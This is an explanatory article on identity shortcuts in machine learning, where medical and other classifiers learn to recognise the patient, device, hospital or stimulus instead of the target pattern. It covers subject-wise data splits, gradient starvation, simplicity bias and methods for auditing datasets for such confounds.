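# Identity shortcuts in deep networks: how models learn to recognise the person, device or site instead of the target pattern, and how to detect and reduce it

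## What an identity shortcut is

An identity shortcut is a decision rule that a machine-learning model uses to predict a label from signs of which person, device or site a sample came from, instead of from the pattern it was built to detect. For instance, a network built to detect Parkinson's disease in the voice may recognise the speaker and return that speaker's diagnosis from the training data. Such a network can score almost perfectly in testing and still be useless for new patients. The problem can arise wherever a dataset has many samples from few sources, as with heart recordings, X-rays from a handful of hospitals or wildlife photographs from fixed cameras.

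### Records, labels and test sets

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Developers train it on *records*, which are single samples such as five seconds of signal, one image, or one set of measurements from a walk. Each record comes with the right answer, called a label, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters little by little until the network's outputs match the labels. A network can match labels by storing them, so developers hold some records back as a test set and score the network on those. The test score is supposed to predict how well the network will do on future data.

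Much of the evidence on identity shortcuts comes from recordings of the body. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and electrocardiography (ECG) measures the heart's through electrodes on the skin. Photoplethysmography (PPG) shines light into the skin and tracks the change in blood volume at each heartbeat. Researchers usually cut such recordings into short segments, so one person contributes many records. For example, a public EEG dataset on dementia yields 69,752 records from 88 people. *Pooled data* are records from several people or sources merged into one training set.

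After pooling records, researchers must choose how to form the test set. A *record-wise split* assigns records to training and test sets at random, so the same person can be in both. A *subject-wise split* puts all of a person's records in one set, so the people in the test set are new to the model. Both terms were already in use in digital health when *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) gave the problem with record-wise splits the name *identity confounding*. The model learns to identify people, which raises its score.

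### From shortcuts in general to identity

Identity shortcuts are a form of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than guessing when stars and moons can appear anywhere, because it has learned to use location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes in the training data, so nothing there marked shape as the intended feature.

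Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they work. An overfitting rule works on the training records but fails on new records from the same distribution. A shortcut works on both, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data. A random test set therefore reveals overfitting but not shortcuts.

A model takes an identity shortcut when it relies on a *signature*, meaning any property of a sample that reveals its identity, instead of the *target pattern*. The target pattern is the property the model should detect, such as the effect of a disease on the heartbeat. The *identity* can be that of a person, device, hospital, recording session, stimulus or place. *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a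 training set in which Van Gogh painted only cats and Picasso only dogs. A model can sort these pictures by brushwork without learning what a cat looks like. It will correctly label any new Picasso of a dog, but it will have no basis for classifying a Monet.

An identity shortcut differs from ordinary overfitting to single records. Memorising the noise in one five-second segment does not help a network classify the next, so the problem is visible in the test score. A signature is a real regularity that recurs in every record of the same person, including records not used in training. The identity shortcut can still be called overfitting if we count people instead of records, since the model has in effect memorised a few dozen examples. A record-wise test cannot detect this because it contains no new people.

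Domain shift is harder to tell apart from an identity shortcut. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, treat each person *i* as a separate domain with a different joint distribution of signals and labels, P<sub>i</sub>(x, y). Brain anatomy, skull thickness and mental strategy all change how the same state appears in signals at the scalp. A model may therefore learn the target pattern in the people it trained on and still fail to detect it in someone new. The score falls on new people in either case, so the fall alone does not reveal an identity shortcut. Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) include this problem among the objections they collect in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Leaving a person out of training may remove a critical part of the pattern, and the model then does badly on that person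 because it has learned too little.

### The three parts of a record

A simple formula keeps these cases apart. Write a record as

x = x<sub>d</sub> + x<sub>s</sub> + x<sub>o</sub>

where x<sub>d</sub> is the target part (d for disease), x<sub>s</sub> the signature, and x<sub>o</sub> everything else, such as momentary noise, movement and the person's ordinary ups and downs. The intended rule computes the label from x<sub>d</sub>. An identity shortcut computes it from x<sub>s</sub>. Overfitting to single records means storing bits of x<sub>o</sub>, and domain shift means that x<sub>d</sub> itself looks different from one person to the next.

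Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, built artificial patients in much this way. Each simulated record had ten features. To every feature they added a disease effect of +0.5 for patients and −0.5 for healthy people, a personal offset that stayed the same across each person's records, a fluctuation drawn afresh for each record, and a small noise term. They varied the spread of the personal offsets from 0 to 2. At a spread of 2, two people with the same diagnosis typically differ by nearly 3 on each feature, while the disease moves a feature by only 1. Telling people apart is then much easier than detecting the disease, and with few people in the data, the record-wise error stayed low while the subject-wise error climbed.

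Adding the three parts together is a simplification. Nobody observes them separately in a real recording, and a disease may well alter the signature instead of adding to it. Which part a property belongs to also depends on the question. Slower walking belongs to x<sub>d</sub> if Parkinson's disease causes it, and to x<sub>s</sub> if the person has always walked slowly.

### Fixed and varying labels

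Recognising a person helps the model only if the person's identity predicts the label. A *fixed label*, as a diagnosis usually is, stays the same in all of a person's records. A *varying label*, such as sleep stage, emotion or whether a seizure is under way, changes within a person. (Li and colleagues call the two kinds of task single-class-per-subject and multi-class-per-subject.) With a fixed label, a model that recognises each person can label all the training data correctly by memorising each person's label. This does not work with a varying label, because knowing who is asleep, for example, does not reveal whether that person is dreaming.

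In practice, a label that could vary for each person may hardly do so in the data at hand. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) uses a dataset in which each recording gets a stress label from a questionnaire, but 14 of the 17 people have the same label in all their recordings. For those 14 the label is fixed, even if the task description suggests that it can vary. A model would still be rewarded for recognising a person whose label varied only slightly, such as someone labelled calm in nine recordings out of ten.

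The most direct comparison of the two kinds comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained the same network on two tasks using one EEG dataset of 50 people. One task was to tell which of two types of sound the person had just heard, a varying label. The other was to tell people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, a fixed label. Switching from a record-wise to a subject-wise split lowered F1 (a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms) by 0.90 points on the sounds and 30.66 points on the disease. Both tasks used the same people, so general differences between people cannot easily explain the gap. However, some of the 30 points may reflect how few people the network had to learn the disease from. With a fixed label and a subject-wise split, it has about 30 people, whereas for the sounds it has thousands of separately labelled records.

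Li and colleagues conclude that for varying labels the identity shortcut "is not available". That holds for the identity of the person, but a varying label can still be tied to another identity, such as that of a video clip. In several well-known EEG datasets on emotion, the designers gave each clip one emotion label and showed the same clips to every participant. A network that can recognise which clip was playing can therefore give the right label, even for a participant it was not trained on. In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) examined three published EEG emotion networks with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's *embeddings* (the lists of numbers that represent each sample inside the network). The probe identified the clip at roughly six to fifteen times the rate of guessing.

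Time within a session can also act as a shortcut. If an experimenter shows all the pictures of dogs in one block and all the pictures of pianos in the next, slow drifts in the signal, unrelated to the pictures, will let a model tell the two blocks apart. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) says that the signal "encodes a clock". Researchers dispute how much this explains the results of the experiment that started the argument. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends the original result and reports that the same models scored at or near chance on data recorded between blocks, while people looked at a blank screen.

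### Twenty people and a perfect score

In a dataset of 10 patients and 10 healthy controls, with 100 records each, a model could recognise every person perfectly but contain no information about the disease.

A record-wise split puts a fifth of the 2,000 records in the test set, so each person has about 80 records in training and 20 in the test. For every test record, the model identifies the person and returns the label that person had in training. It gets all 400 test records right. Its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, is 1.0.

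If the data are instead split by person, with 8 patients and 8 controls for training and 2 of each for testing, the model has no memorised label for any of the four test people. It may match each of them to the most similar person in the training set and return that person's label. Because this resemblance is unrelated to the disease, the model will be right half the time on average, and its expected AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

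A published score can be well above the average by chance. All the records of a new person tend to resemble those of one particular person in the training data, so the model gets the new person entirely right or entirely wrong. A test with 400 records from four new people therefore has only four independent trials. If each is in effect a coin toss, the model will score 75% or better nearly one time in three.

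Saeb and colleagues make the same point with a single measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Given ten records from each person, a model can label all their remaining records correctly, because each speed belongs to only one person. Its accuracy is about 50% for a person who wasn't in the training data.

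The numbers in the example are plausible. Chaibub Neto and colleagues studied smartphone voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 controls, with at least 100 recordings per person, and concluded that a classifier trained and tested on a record-wise split was mostly identifying the speakers. Li and colleagues point out that results on new people often beat chance, so a real network, unlike the one imagined here, usually learns some of the target pattern along with the signatures.

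### Two ways a signature misleads

In the twenty-person example, the score was wrong because the same people were in the training and test data. A subject-wise split prevents this by putting each person's data in only one of the two sets. The model may still learn the signatures in training, but they won't raise its test score.

A signature can also belong to a whole group of people, and then splitting the data by person does not help. If most patients come from one hospital and most controls from another, traces of the hospital correlate with the label in both the training and test data, even though no person is in both. The standard example is a chest X-ray study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with images from the US National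 Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did, and kept the training and test patients separate. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Their network reached 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. A network they trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

The same pattern appears in a 2026 study, *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, in which Sifat, Akter and colleagues analysed how 133 people walked across a pressure-sensitive mat. One site supplied 49 people with Parkinson's disease and no controls, a second supplied 49 controls and no patients, and a third supplied 35 people from both groups. With a subject-wise split, a model that used 159 gait measurements reached an AUROC of 0.882, while a model that received only the site's name reached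 0.955. Within the third site, the gait model's AUROC was 0.668. With only 35 people there, the 95% interval ran from 0.477 to 0.836, so the model may have been no better than guessing.

Developers can also create a group signature while trying to improve their data. Because cancers are rare in breast screening, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested adding cancer cases from two public collections to a Canadian screening dataset. All the normal images still came from the Canadian programme, so images from the other collections were always abnormal. AUROC on Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to 0.620. The same pretrained network could tell the three collections apart almost without error, even though the images were processed identically and the data were split by patient. These results are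 consistent with a shortcut, but the added cancers were also easier to see than those in screening, and domain shift would lower the score as well.

Groups can be defined by personal traits such as age as well as by hospital. Little and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which all the healthy people are younger than the ill ones. A model can detect many signs of ageing in a recording, and a subject-wise split does not remove them, yet everyone may trust the result because the split was done correctly. Lin and colleagues extend the concern to any stable personal trait that correlates with the diagnosis among the people recruited, and call this problem the Identity Trap. A high score on new people may then come from a true marker of the disease, the trait, or both. Recruiting more people in the same way will not show which, because the trait and the diagnosis will be correlated in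 them too.

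## Why training prefers the signature

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its error on the training records. It does not distinguish signs of disease from signs of who the patient is. Learning a signature that correlates with the label also lowers the error, often sooner and more completely than learning the target pattern.

### Two features and a shrinking error

A logistic regression, which has one weight per feature and no hidden layers, is enough to show the effect. Let the label y be +1 for patients and −1 for controls. The target feature x<sub>d</sub> equals 0.5y plus noise, so it is right on average but often wrong for a single record. The signature x<sub>s</sub> equals 2y, with no noise. The model computes a score

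f = w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub> + w<sub>s</sub>x<sub>s</sub>

and converts it into a probability. Write q = 1/(1 + e<sup>yf</sup>) for the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, gradient descent raises each weight at a rate proportional to the average of q·y·x, where x is the feature belonging to that weight. This average is the size of the gradient.

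Both weights start at zero, so the model gives every record even odds and q is 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the target and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the signature, so the signature's weight grows four times as fast. As the signature's weight grows, q shrinks on every record, and both gradients shrink because q is a factor in each. The table holds the target's weight at zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

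| Signature weight w<sub>s</sub> | Probability on the wrong label, q | Gradient for the target | Gradient for the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.036 |

By the time the signature's weight reaches 2, the target feature's gradient has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.009. The target feature is as informative as it was at the start, but hardly any error is left for it to correct.

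This model would misclassify a new, healthy person whose signature happens to be +2. The signature adds 4 to the score, which alone gives a predicted probability of disease of 98%. The target feature averages −0.5 for this person, so its weight would have to be 8 to cancel the signature's contribution, but at that point in training it is at most 0.5.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Under their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and occur in the same records. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their parameters.

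Their demonstration used points in two interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network used one coordinate and ignored the other. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

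Starvation depends on the strong feature predicting the correct label for nearly every record. If the signature gave the wrong label for one record in ten, q would stay high on those records, leaving errors for the target feature to correct. When each signature has a fixed label, there are no such records.

### Strong and simple features come first

Depth adds a second reason for the signature to come first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the training of deep linear networks exactly. (These have several layers but only multiply and add.) Such a network learns a pattern of strength s in a time of about

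t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the pace of training and ε is the small value from which the pattern's weight starts. With ε at 0.001, a pattern of strength 2 takes 3.8τ and one of strength 0.5 takes 12.4τ. A network with a single layer learns both at the same rate if the inputs are uncorrelated, so the ordering comes from depth. The weak pattern does arrive eventually in this theory, since each pattern explains a separate part of the output. When two features explain the same label, starvation can stop the weaker one from arriving at all.

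A feature's simplicity matters as well as its strength. Networks tend to rely on the simplest useful feature, which is called *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. They gave networks one feature that needed a single piece and was right 95% of the time, along with many that needed six pieces and were always right. The networks scored about 95%, and scrambling all the harder features made no difference. Without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%.

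The same study stacked handwritten digits on top of photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on the photographs.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it). In one test, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times larger. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and the excess grew with depth. Linear models showed almost no excess. The logistic regression above is also linear, but it used the signature because the signature was more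 reliable as well as larger, as any good classifier of those training records would have done.

Longer training might seem an obvious remedy, since a slow feature would get time to catch up. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a reason to doubt it. They analysed a linear network trained with squared error on clustered data. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

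πm/(v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the records, m its distance from the origin, and v the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and v = 0.5. A cluster with 45% of the records ends with a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% ends with 0.09, even after training has converged. If v is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance thus comes from noise combined with unequal numbers. Experiments on a standard image network, ResNet-18, agreed with the theory in that the shortcuts were more available and less predictive.

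### When the harder feature wins

Networks do not always rely on the easier feature, and the training algorithm partly determines whether they do. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks on handwritten digits, each with one lit pixel whose position indicated the correct label. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the networks relied mainly on the digit's shape as long as the pixel was faint. With Muon, a newer optimiser that learns strong and weak features at the same rate, they started using the pixel sooner. When the pixel was bright, the result reversed, and networks trained with Muon did better on digits without the pixel. Gradient descent favours the strongest feature in the data, which may be the target pattern.

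The amount of data matters too. In Paren (2026), *Sometimes less is more*, each feature was a string of bits, and the label depended on whether an odd number of bits in a hidden subset were on. Longer strings are harder to learn. One feature had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time. Paren varied the length and reliability of the other. With 80,000 or more training examples, both a plain network and a transformer used the more predictive feature, even when it was harder to learn. But when Paren combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with a single perfect one, the transformer failed to learn the perfect feature if it was long enough, even with an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

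Even the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles are a more tractable problem than they first seemed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to get networks to use the vehicle half, by treating the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as the important features.

However, a network's preference for the more predictive feature gives little protection against identity shortcuts. These experiments mostly pit an easy, unreliable feature against a harder, reliable one. When each person, device or site has a fixed label, the signature is the reliable feature, at least on the training data.

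### Fitting any diagnosis to 65 people

The signature in the logistic regression was already aligned with the label, but real signatures are not grouped by diagnosis. One patient may have a thick skull and another a fast heartbeat, and some controls will have both. To predict the label from signatures, a network needs a combination of these traits that is positive for every patient and negative for every control. With few people and many dimensions, such a combination always exists.

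Suppose a network represents each of n people by their average embedding, a point in d dimensions. A linear classifier divides this space with a hyperplane (a straight line when d = 2), which is set by d weights and a bias. The classifier fits a given set of diagnoses if the weights and bias map each person's embedding to that person's label, +1 or −1. This gives n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution for any set of labels.

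Two of the three models that Lin and colleagues tested produce embeddings of 200 numbers, and one of their datasets has 65 people, 36 with Alzheimer's disease and 29 without. A hyperplane can therefore separate the two groups, and it could do so equally well if the diagnoses had been assigned at random. The hyperplane will also classify individual records correctly if each person's records lie close enough together, as they do when the signature is strong.

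For larger groups, Cover's function-counting theorem gives the number of labellings that a hyperplane can produce. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states it as an upper limit, which points in general position reach:

2 · Σ<sub>i=0…d</sub> C(n − 1, i)

C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n − 1. With d = 200, a linear classifier can fit all 2<sup>n</sup> possible labellings of up to 201 people. It can fit exactly half of them at 402 people, and fewer than one in 100,000 at 500. A linear classifier that fits the diagnoses of 500 people perfectly has therefore almost certainly found some real regularity, though this could reflect the hospital or the patients' age instead of the disease.

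More records from the same 65 people do not change this count, because the classifier still has only 65 labels to fit.

The number of dimensions can overstate the risk. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are possible when points are not in general position. If the 65 people differed along only 20 of the 200 dimensions, a hyperplane could produce about 0.2% of all labellings. But when developers train the whole network, the embeddings can also move, which gives the network more freedom than the formula accounts for. The count shows only that a network *could* fit the labels by identity, and a hyperplane based on the target pattern may fit them too.

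### More people or more records

Which of the two rules a network learns may depend on how the dataset grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs

L + N·D

bits, where L is the length of the rule itself, N the number of records, and D the average number of extra bits per record needed to correct its predictions. Short rules win on small datasets and accurate rules on large ones.

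They tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. When the digits had a colour that was easy to use but less reliable than their shape, networks used colour on small datasets and shape on larger ones. In another version, each image had a small watermark from a bank of patterns tied to its source. The watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did, but a network had to memorise them. Networks used shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. A larger bank of patterns delayed the switch. Across all the set-ups, the dataset sizes at which networks switched correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

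The watermarks behave much like personal signatures, so we can try the formula on people, using hypothetical figures. Suppose memorising one person's signature and label takes 100 bits. A rule for the disease takes 5,000 bits, regardless of the number of people, and leaves 0.2 extra bits per record.

- With 1,000 records per person, the disease rule leaves 200 extra bits per person. Memorising costs 100, so it is cheaper for any number of people.
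- With 100 records per person, the disease rule leaves only 20 extra bits per person. Memorising costs 80 bits more than that, and the disease rule becomes cheaper from 63 people on (5,000 / 80 = 62.5).

On this account, recording the same people for longer makes training favour memorising them more strongly, while recruiting more people weakens that preference, provided each contributes few enough records. But a hospital's signature needs only one description for all its patients, so recruiting more of them does not lengthen that description. This account is idealised, because real networks mix features and shift gradually between them, and a network that has stored many signatures may need fewer bits for the next.

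### What pretraining may add

An embedding's contents depend on how developers trained the network that produces it. A *foundation model* is a large network that developers pretrain on unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks. For EEG, they typically hide parts of each recording and train the network to reconstruct them from the rest.

With a squared-error loss, a component of the signal can contribute to the loss only in proportion to its variance. Suppose a steady background has a variance of 100 and a rhythm affected by the disease has a variance of 4. A network that reconstructs the background perfectly and ignores the rhythm removes 96% of the error. EEG has such a background. Its power declines broadly from low to high frequencies, and the shape of this decline differs between people and persists across sessions. Pretraining may therefore favour the part of the signal that identifies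 people.

This explanation is a conjecture. Lin and colleagues discuss it as a possible cause of their results but did not test it in isolation, and the results for one of the models they studied, REVE, fit it poorly. REVE's developers used the absolute error instead of the squared error, partly to limit the influence of large amplitudes. In the example, that would reduce the imbalance between background and rhythm from 25:1 to 5:1. Yet a linear classifier recognised people from REVE's embeddings with a balanced accuracy (the share of each person's records identified correctly, averaged over people) of 97% to 99.5%, against 59% to 93% for the other two models. REVE also differs from them in architecture and training data, so this comparison can neither confirm nor refute the conjecture.

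Studies of supervised image networks offer some indirect support. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that, early in training, networks pick up the features with the most variance. In its dataset of coloured digits, colour alone accounted for 25% of the variance. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few low-frequency components of images, although the many high-frequency components predicted the label better.

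Pretraining could also help. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network pretrained on varied sources has already learned part of what a robust rule requires, so it can learn that rule from fewer labelled records. This would work only if the pretrained network still represents the target pattern in a usable form. In Lin and colleagues' tests, adapting the models to a diagnosis or mental state further increased the differences between people in the embeddings.

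## Listing the identities in a dataset and measuring how readable they are

A model can take an identity shortcut only if some identity predicts the label and can be detected in the records. Developers, or outside reviewers who have the data, can measure both before anyone trains a model for the task itself.

### The inventory

The first step is to list every identity that a record carries. Metadata usually include the person and often the hospital. The operator, session or recruitment batch may appear only in file headers or folder names, or be known only to staff, so it helps to ask the people who collected the data. Each identity on the list needs at least one physical carrier, which is something that brings it into the model's input.

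| Identity | Typical carriers |
|---|---|
| Person | Skull thickness, position of the heart, resting brain rhythms, gait |
| Device | Sensor noise, filters, sampling rate, image size, file compression |
| Site | Its devices and protocols, mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz, lettering or metal markers on X-rays |
| Operator | Electrode placement, framing of a photograph, pen marks on the skin |
| Session | Fit of the cap or strap, electrode contact, tiredness |
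| Date | Software updates, new parts, season |
| Stimulus | Brightness, loudness and timing of a clip, through the brain's response to them |
| Recruitment batch | Age, medication, and anything above that changed between batches |

Several features of the data often reveal the same identity. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a collection of skin images from two clinics, one for cancer and one for general dermatology. The clinics used different cameras, and images from the cancer clinic often included a ruler, because clinicians use rulers to track the growth of tumours. Cropping out the rulers would leave the differences between the cameras, which could still reveal the clinic.

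Looking through the images does not rule out a carrier either. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (*Data AUDIT*, 2023) added random noise to some skin images and trained a network to pick out the noisy ones. They repeated this with weaker noise, until people could no longer see it. The network recognised noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 perfectly. At 0.01 it reached an AUROC of 0.71, and at 0.001 it did no better than chance.

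### Cross-tabulating identity and label

The next step is to count how often each identity occurs with each label. Take 100 patients and 100 controls, and two devices:

| | Device 1 | Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 25 |
| Controls | 25 | 75 |

The *phi coefficient* (φ) is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, and runs from −1 to 1. If the top row of the table holds the counts a and b, and the bottom row c and d, then

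φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here φ = (5,625 − 625) / 10,000 = 0.5. A model that uses only the device, answering "patient" for device 1 and "control" otherwise, classifies 75 patients and 75 controls correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. When there are equal numbers of patients and controls, and equal numbers of people on each device, the accuracy of such a rule is (1 + φ)/2 for positive φ.

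φ is easier to misread when the disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill, each device covers 500 people, and 95 of the patients are on device 1. Then φ is only 0.3, which looks mild next to 0.5. But the device alone gives an AUROC of 0.75, exactly as in the balanced example, and φ could not have exceeded 0.33 with these group sizes. It therefore makes sense to report the AUROC of the identity alone next to φ.

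The table should count people, even if the model will train on records. If researchers randomly assign two patients and two controls to two devices, with two people per device, there is a one in three chance that both patients will use one device and both controls the other, however many records each person supplies.

For identities with more than two values, auditors can use *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label, in bits, from knowing the identity. In the balanced example, knowing the device reduces the uncertainty by 0.19 bits out of a possible 1 bit. When each person's label is fixed, no calculation is needed for the person, because knowing who they are removes all the uncertainty.

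Identities also need cross-tabulating with each other. If one hospital owns device 1 and the other owns device 2, the data cannot show whether a model has recognised the hospital or the device.

### Testing a recogniser on the right records

One can test whether a network can read an identity from the records by training it to predict that identity instead of the label. This recogniser needs its own test set, and the right test records depend on the identity.

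A person recogniser can only identify people it was trained on, so the training and test sets must contain the same people. A diagnostic model, by contrast, should be tested on people who are not in its training data. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026), an audit of EEG foundation models, therefore tests identification only on people who are in the reference data.

The test records should come from a different day than the training records, because neighbouring segments share much more than the person. Özdenizci, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning in EEG Biometrics*, recorded ten people on three days each and trained a network to identify the person from half a second of EEG. The network was right about 99% of the time when training and test segments came from the same day, but 62% to 69% of the time when it trained on two days and was tested on the third.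 Guessing would give 10%, so part of what identifies a person lasts from one day to another. The rest of the 99% came from something specific to the day. A small classifier using the network's embeddings could tell the two training days apart 76% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

If each person attended only one session, the best available option is to leave a time gap between the training and test segments. Tai uses such gaps as a check on neighbouring segments, but a gap cannot separate the effect of the person from that of the session.

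Tests of how well a network can recognise devices, sites or batches should use people who are not in the training set. Most people are recorded on only one device, so a network trained to recognise devices could take an identity shortcut by recognising the person and inferring the device from that.

### Comparing with chance

With n equally common identities, random guessing is right 1/n of the time. But if 90% of the records come from one device, a network that always predicts that device is right 90% of the time, so balanced accuracy is a better measure. In small datasets, a recogniser can also beat 1/n by luck. Shuffling the identity labels many times and repeating the test each time shows how often chance alone gives a score at least as high as the real one. When the identities are devices, the shuffling has to keep each person's records together, because they are not independent.

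A correlation between identity and label can also make identity seem more readable than it is. Suppose a network in the balanced example above detects the disease perfectly but cannot detect the device at all. If it answers "device 1" for every patient and "device 2" for every control, it will be right about the device 75% of the time.

Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with a fictitious artefact. They left a set of skin images unchanged but labelled some of them as having the artefact, more often the malignant ones. When the labels followed malignancy closely enough, networks predicted the artefact label well above chance on images they had not trained on. The effect vanished when the researchers measured how much information the predictions carried about the artefact label among images with the same diagnosis. A recogniser's balanced accuracy should likewise be calculated separately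 for patients and controls. In the device example, it would be 50% in both groups.

### How readable people are

Reviews of EEG often quote an identification accuracy from a network that was not built to identify people. In *Learning Invariant Representations from EEG via Adversarial Inference*, Ozdenizci, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether a person was imagining moving their left or right hand, and trained a second classifier to identify the person from the networks' embeddings. According to Li and colleagues, the accuracy of identification from a standard network's embeddings was 62.6% among 40 people, compared with 2.5% by guessing. Each person had only one recording session, so the classifier may have partly recognised the session rather than the person.

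Recognition from other body signals works at least as well. Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Does de-identification of data from wearable Biometric Monitoring Technologies*, reviewed 72 studies on recognising people from wearable sensors. Of the 57 that reported the share of correct identifications, all but four put it between 86% and 100%, and the recordings they needed lasted from 1 to 300 seconds. Some examples from the review:

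- For five firefighters, single heartbeats from an ECG were enough for near-perfect recognition six months after the training data.
- Ten heartbeats identified the wearer 96% of the time among 33 people who wore ECG clothing in daily life over six weeks.
- Two seconds of EEG from a single electrode gave 95% among 46 people at rest.
- Ten seconds of walking with a motion sensor on the wrist identified all 30 people in one study.

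These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The review only included studies that demonstrated identification, so it is unlikely to contain failures. Nearly all the studies had fewer than 100 participants, and where researchers reported health, all participants but one were healthy. Accuracy also varied with the position of the sensor. In one study, researchers identified people from the body's electrical resistance 96% of the time at the wrist but 78% at the finger.

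Some signals reveal less about identity. *PRI-Attack* (Alam, 2021) used data from wearable devices in four groups of people. Accuracy in identifying the wearer from the PPG signal fell from 70% among 5 people to 66% among 28, and accuracy from skin temperature fell from 49% to 35%. The groups also differed in age and activity, and the 28 people wore a different device from the others, so group size may not explain the whole decline.

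Individuals can be identified even in a large group if the signature is rich enough. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, used brain scans of 862 people to calculate how strongly the activity of each brain region correlated with that of every other. They then matched each person's pattern to the most similar one from another day. After they removed activity common to everyone, up to 99.5% of the matches were correct, compared with about 1 in 862 expected from guessing.

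For chest X-rays, the reference work is *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021), by Packhäuser and colleagues. On a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, their network determined whether two images came from the same patient with an AUROC of 0.994. *X-ray Recognition* (Liang, 2023) also reports high accuracy, using a method from face recognition that places images of the same patient close together in the embedding space and images of different patients far apart. Networks can also predict a patient's race from medical images in which nobody expected to find it.

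### How readable datasets are

A model can learn to recognise which dataset an image came from, much as it can learn to recognise a person. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to tell which of 12 collections an ordinary photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by guessing. Larger and more varied collections have not solved the problem. Liu and He (2024) repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with a modern network and three very large collections from the web, and accuracy was 84.7%, against 33% by guessing.

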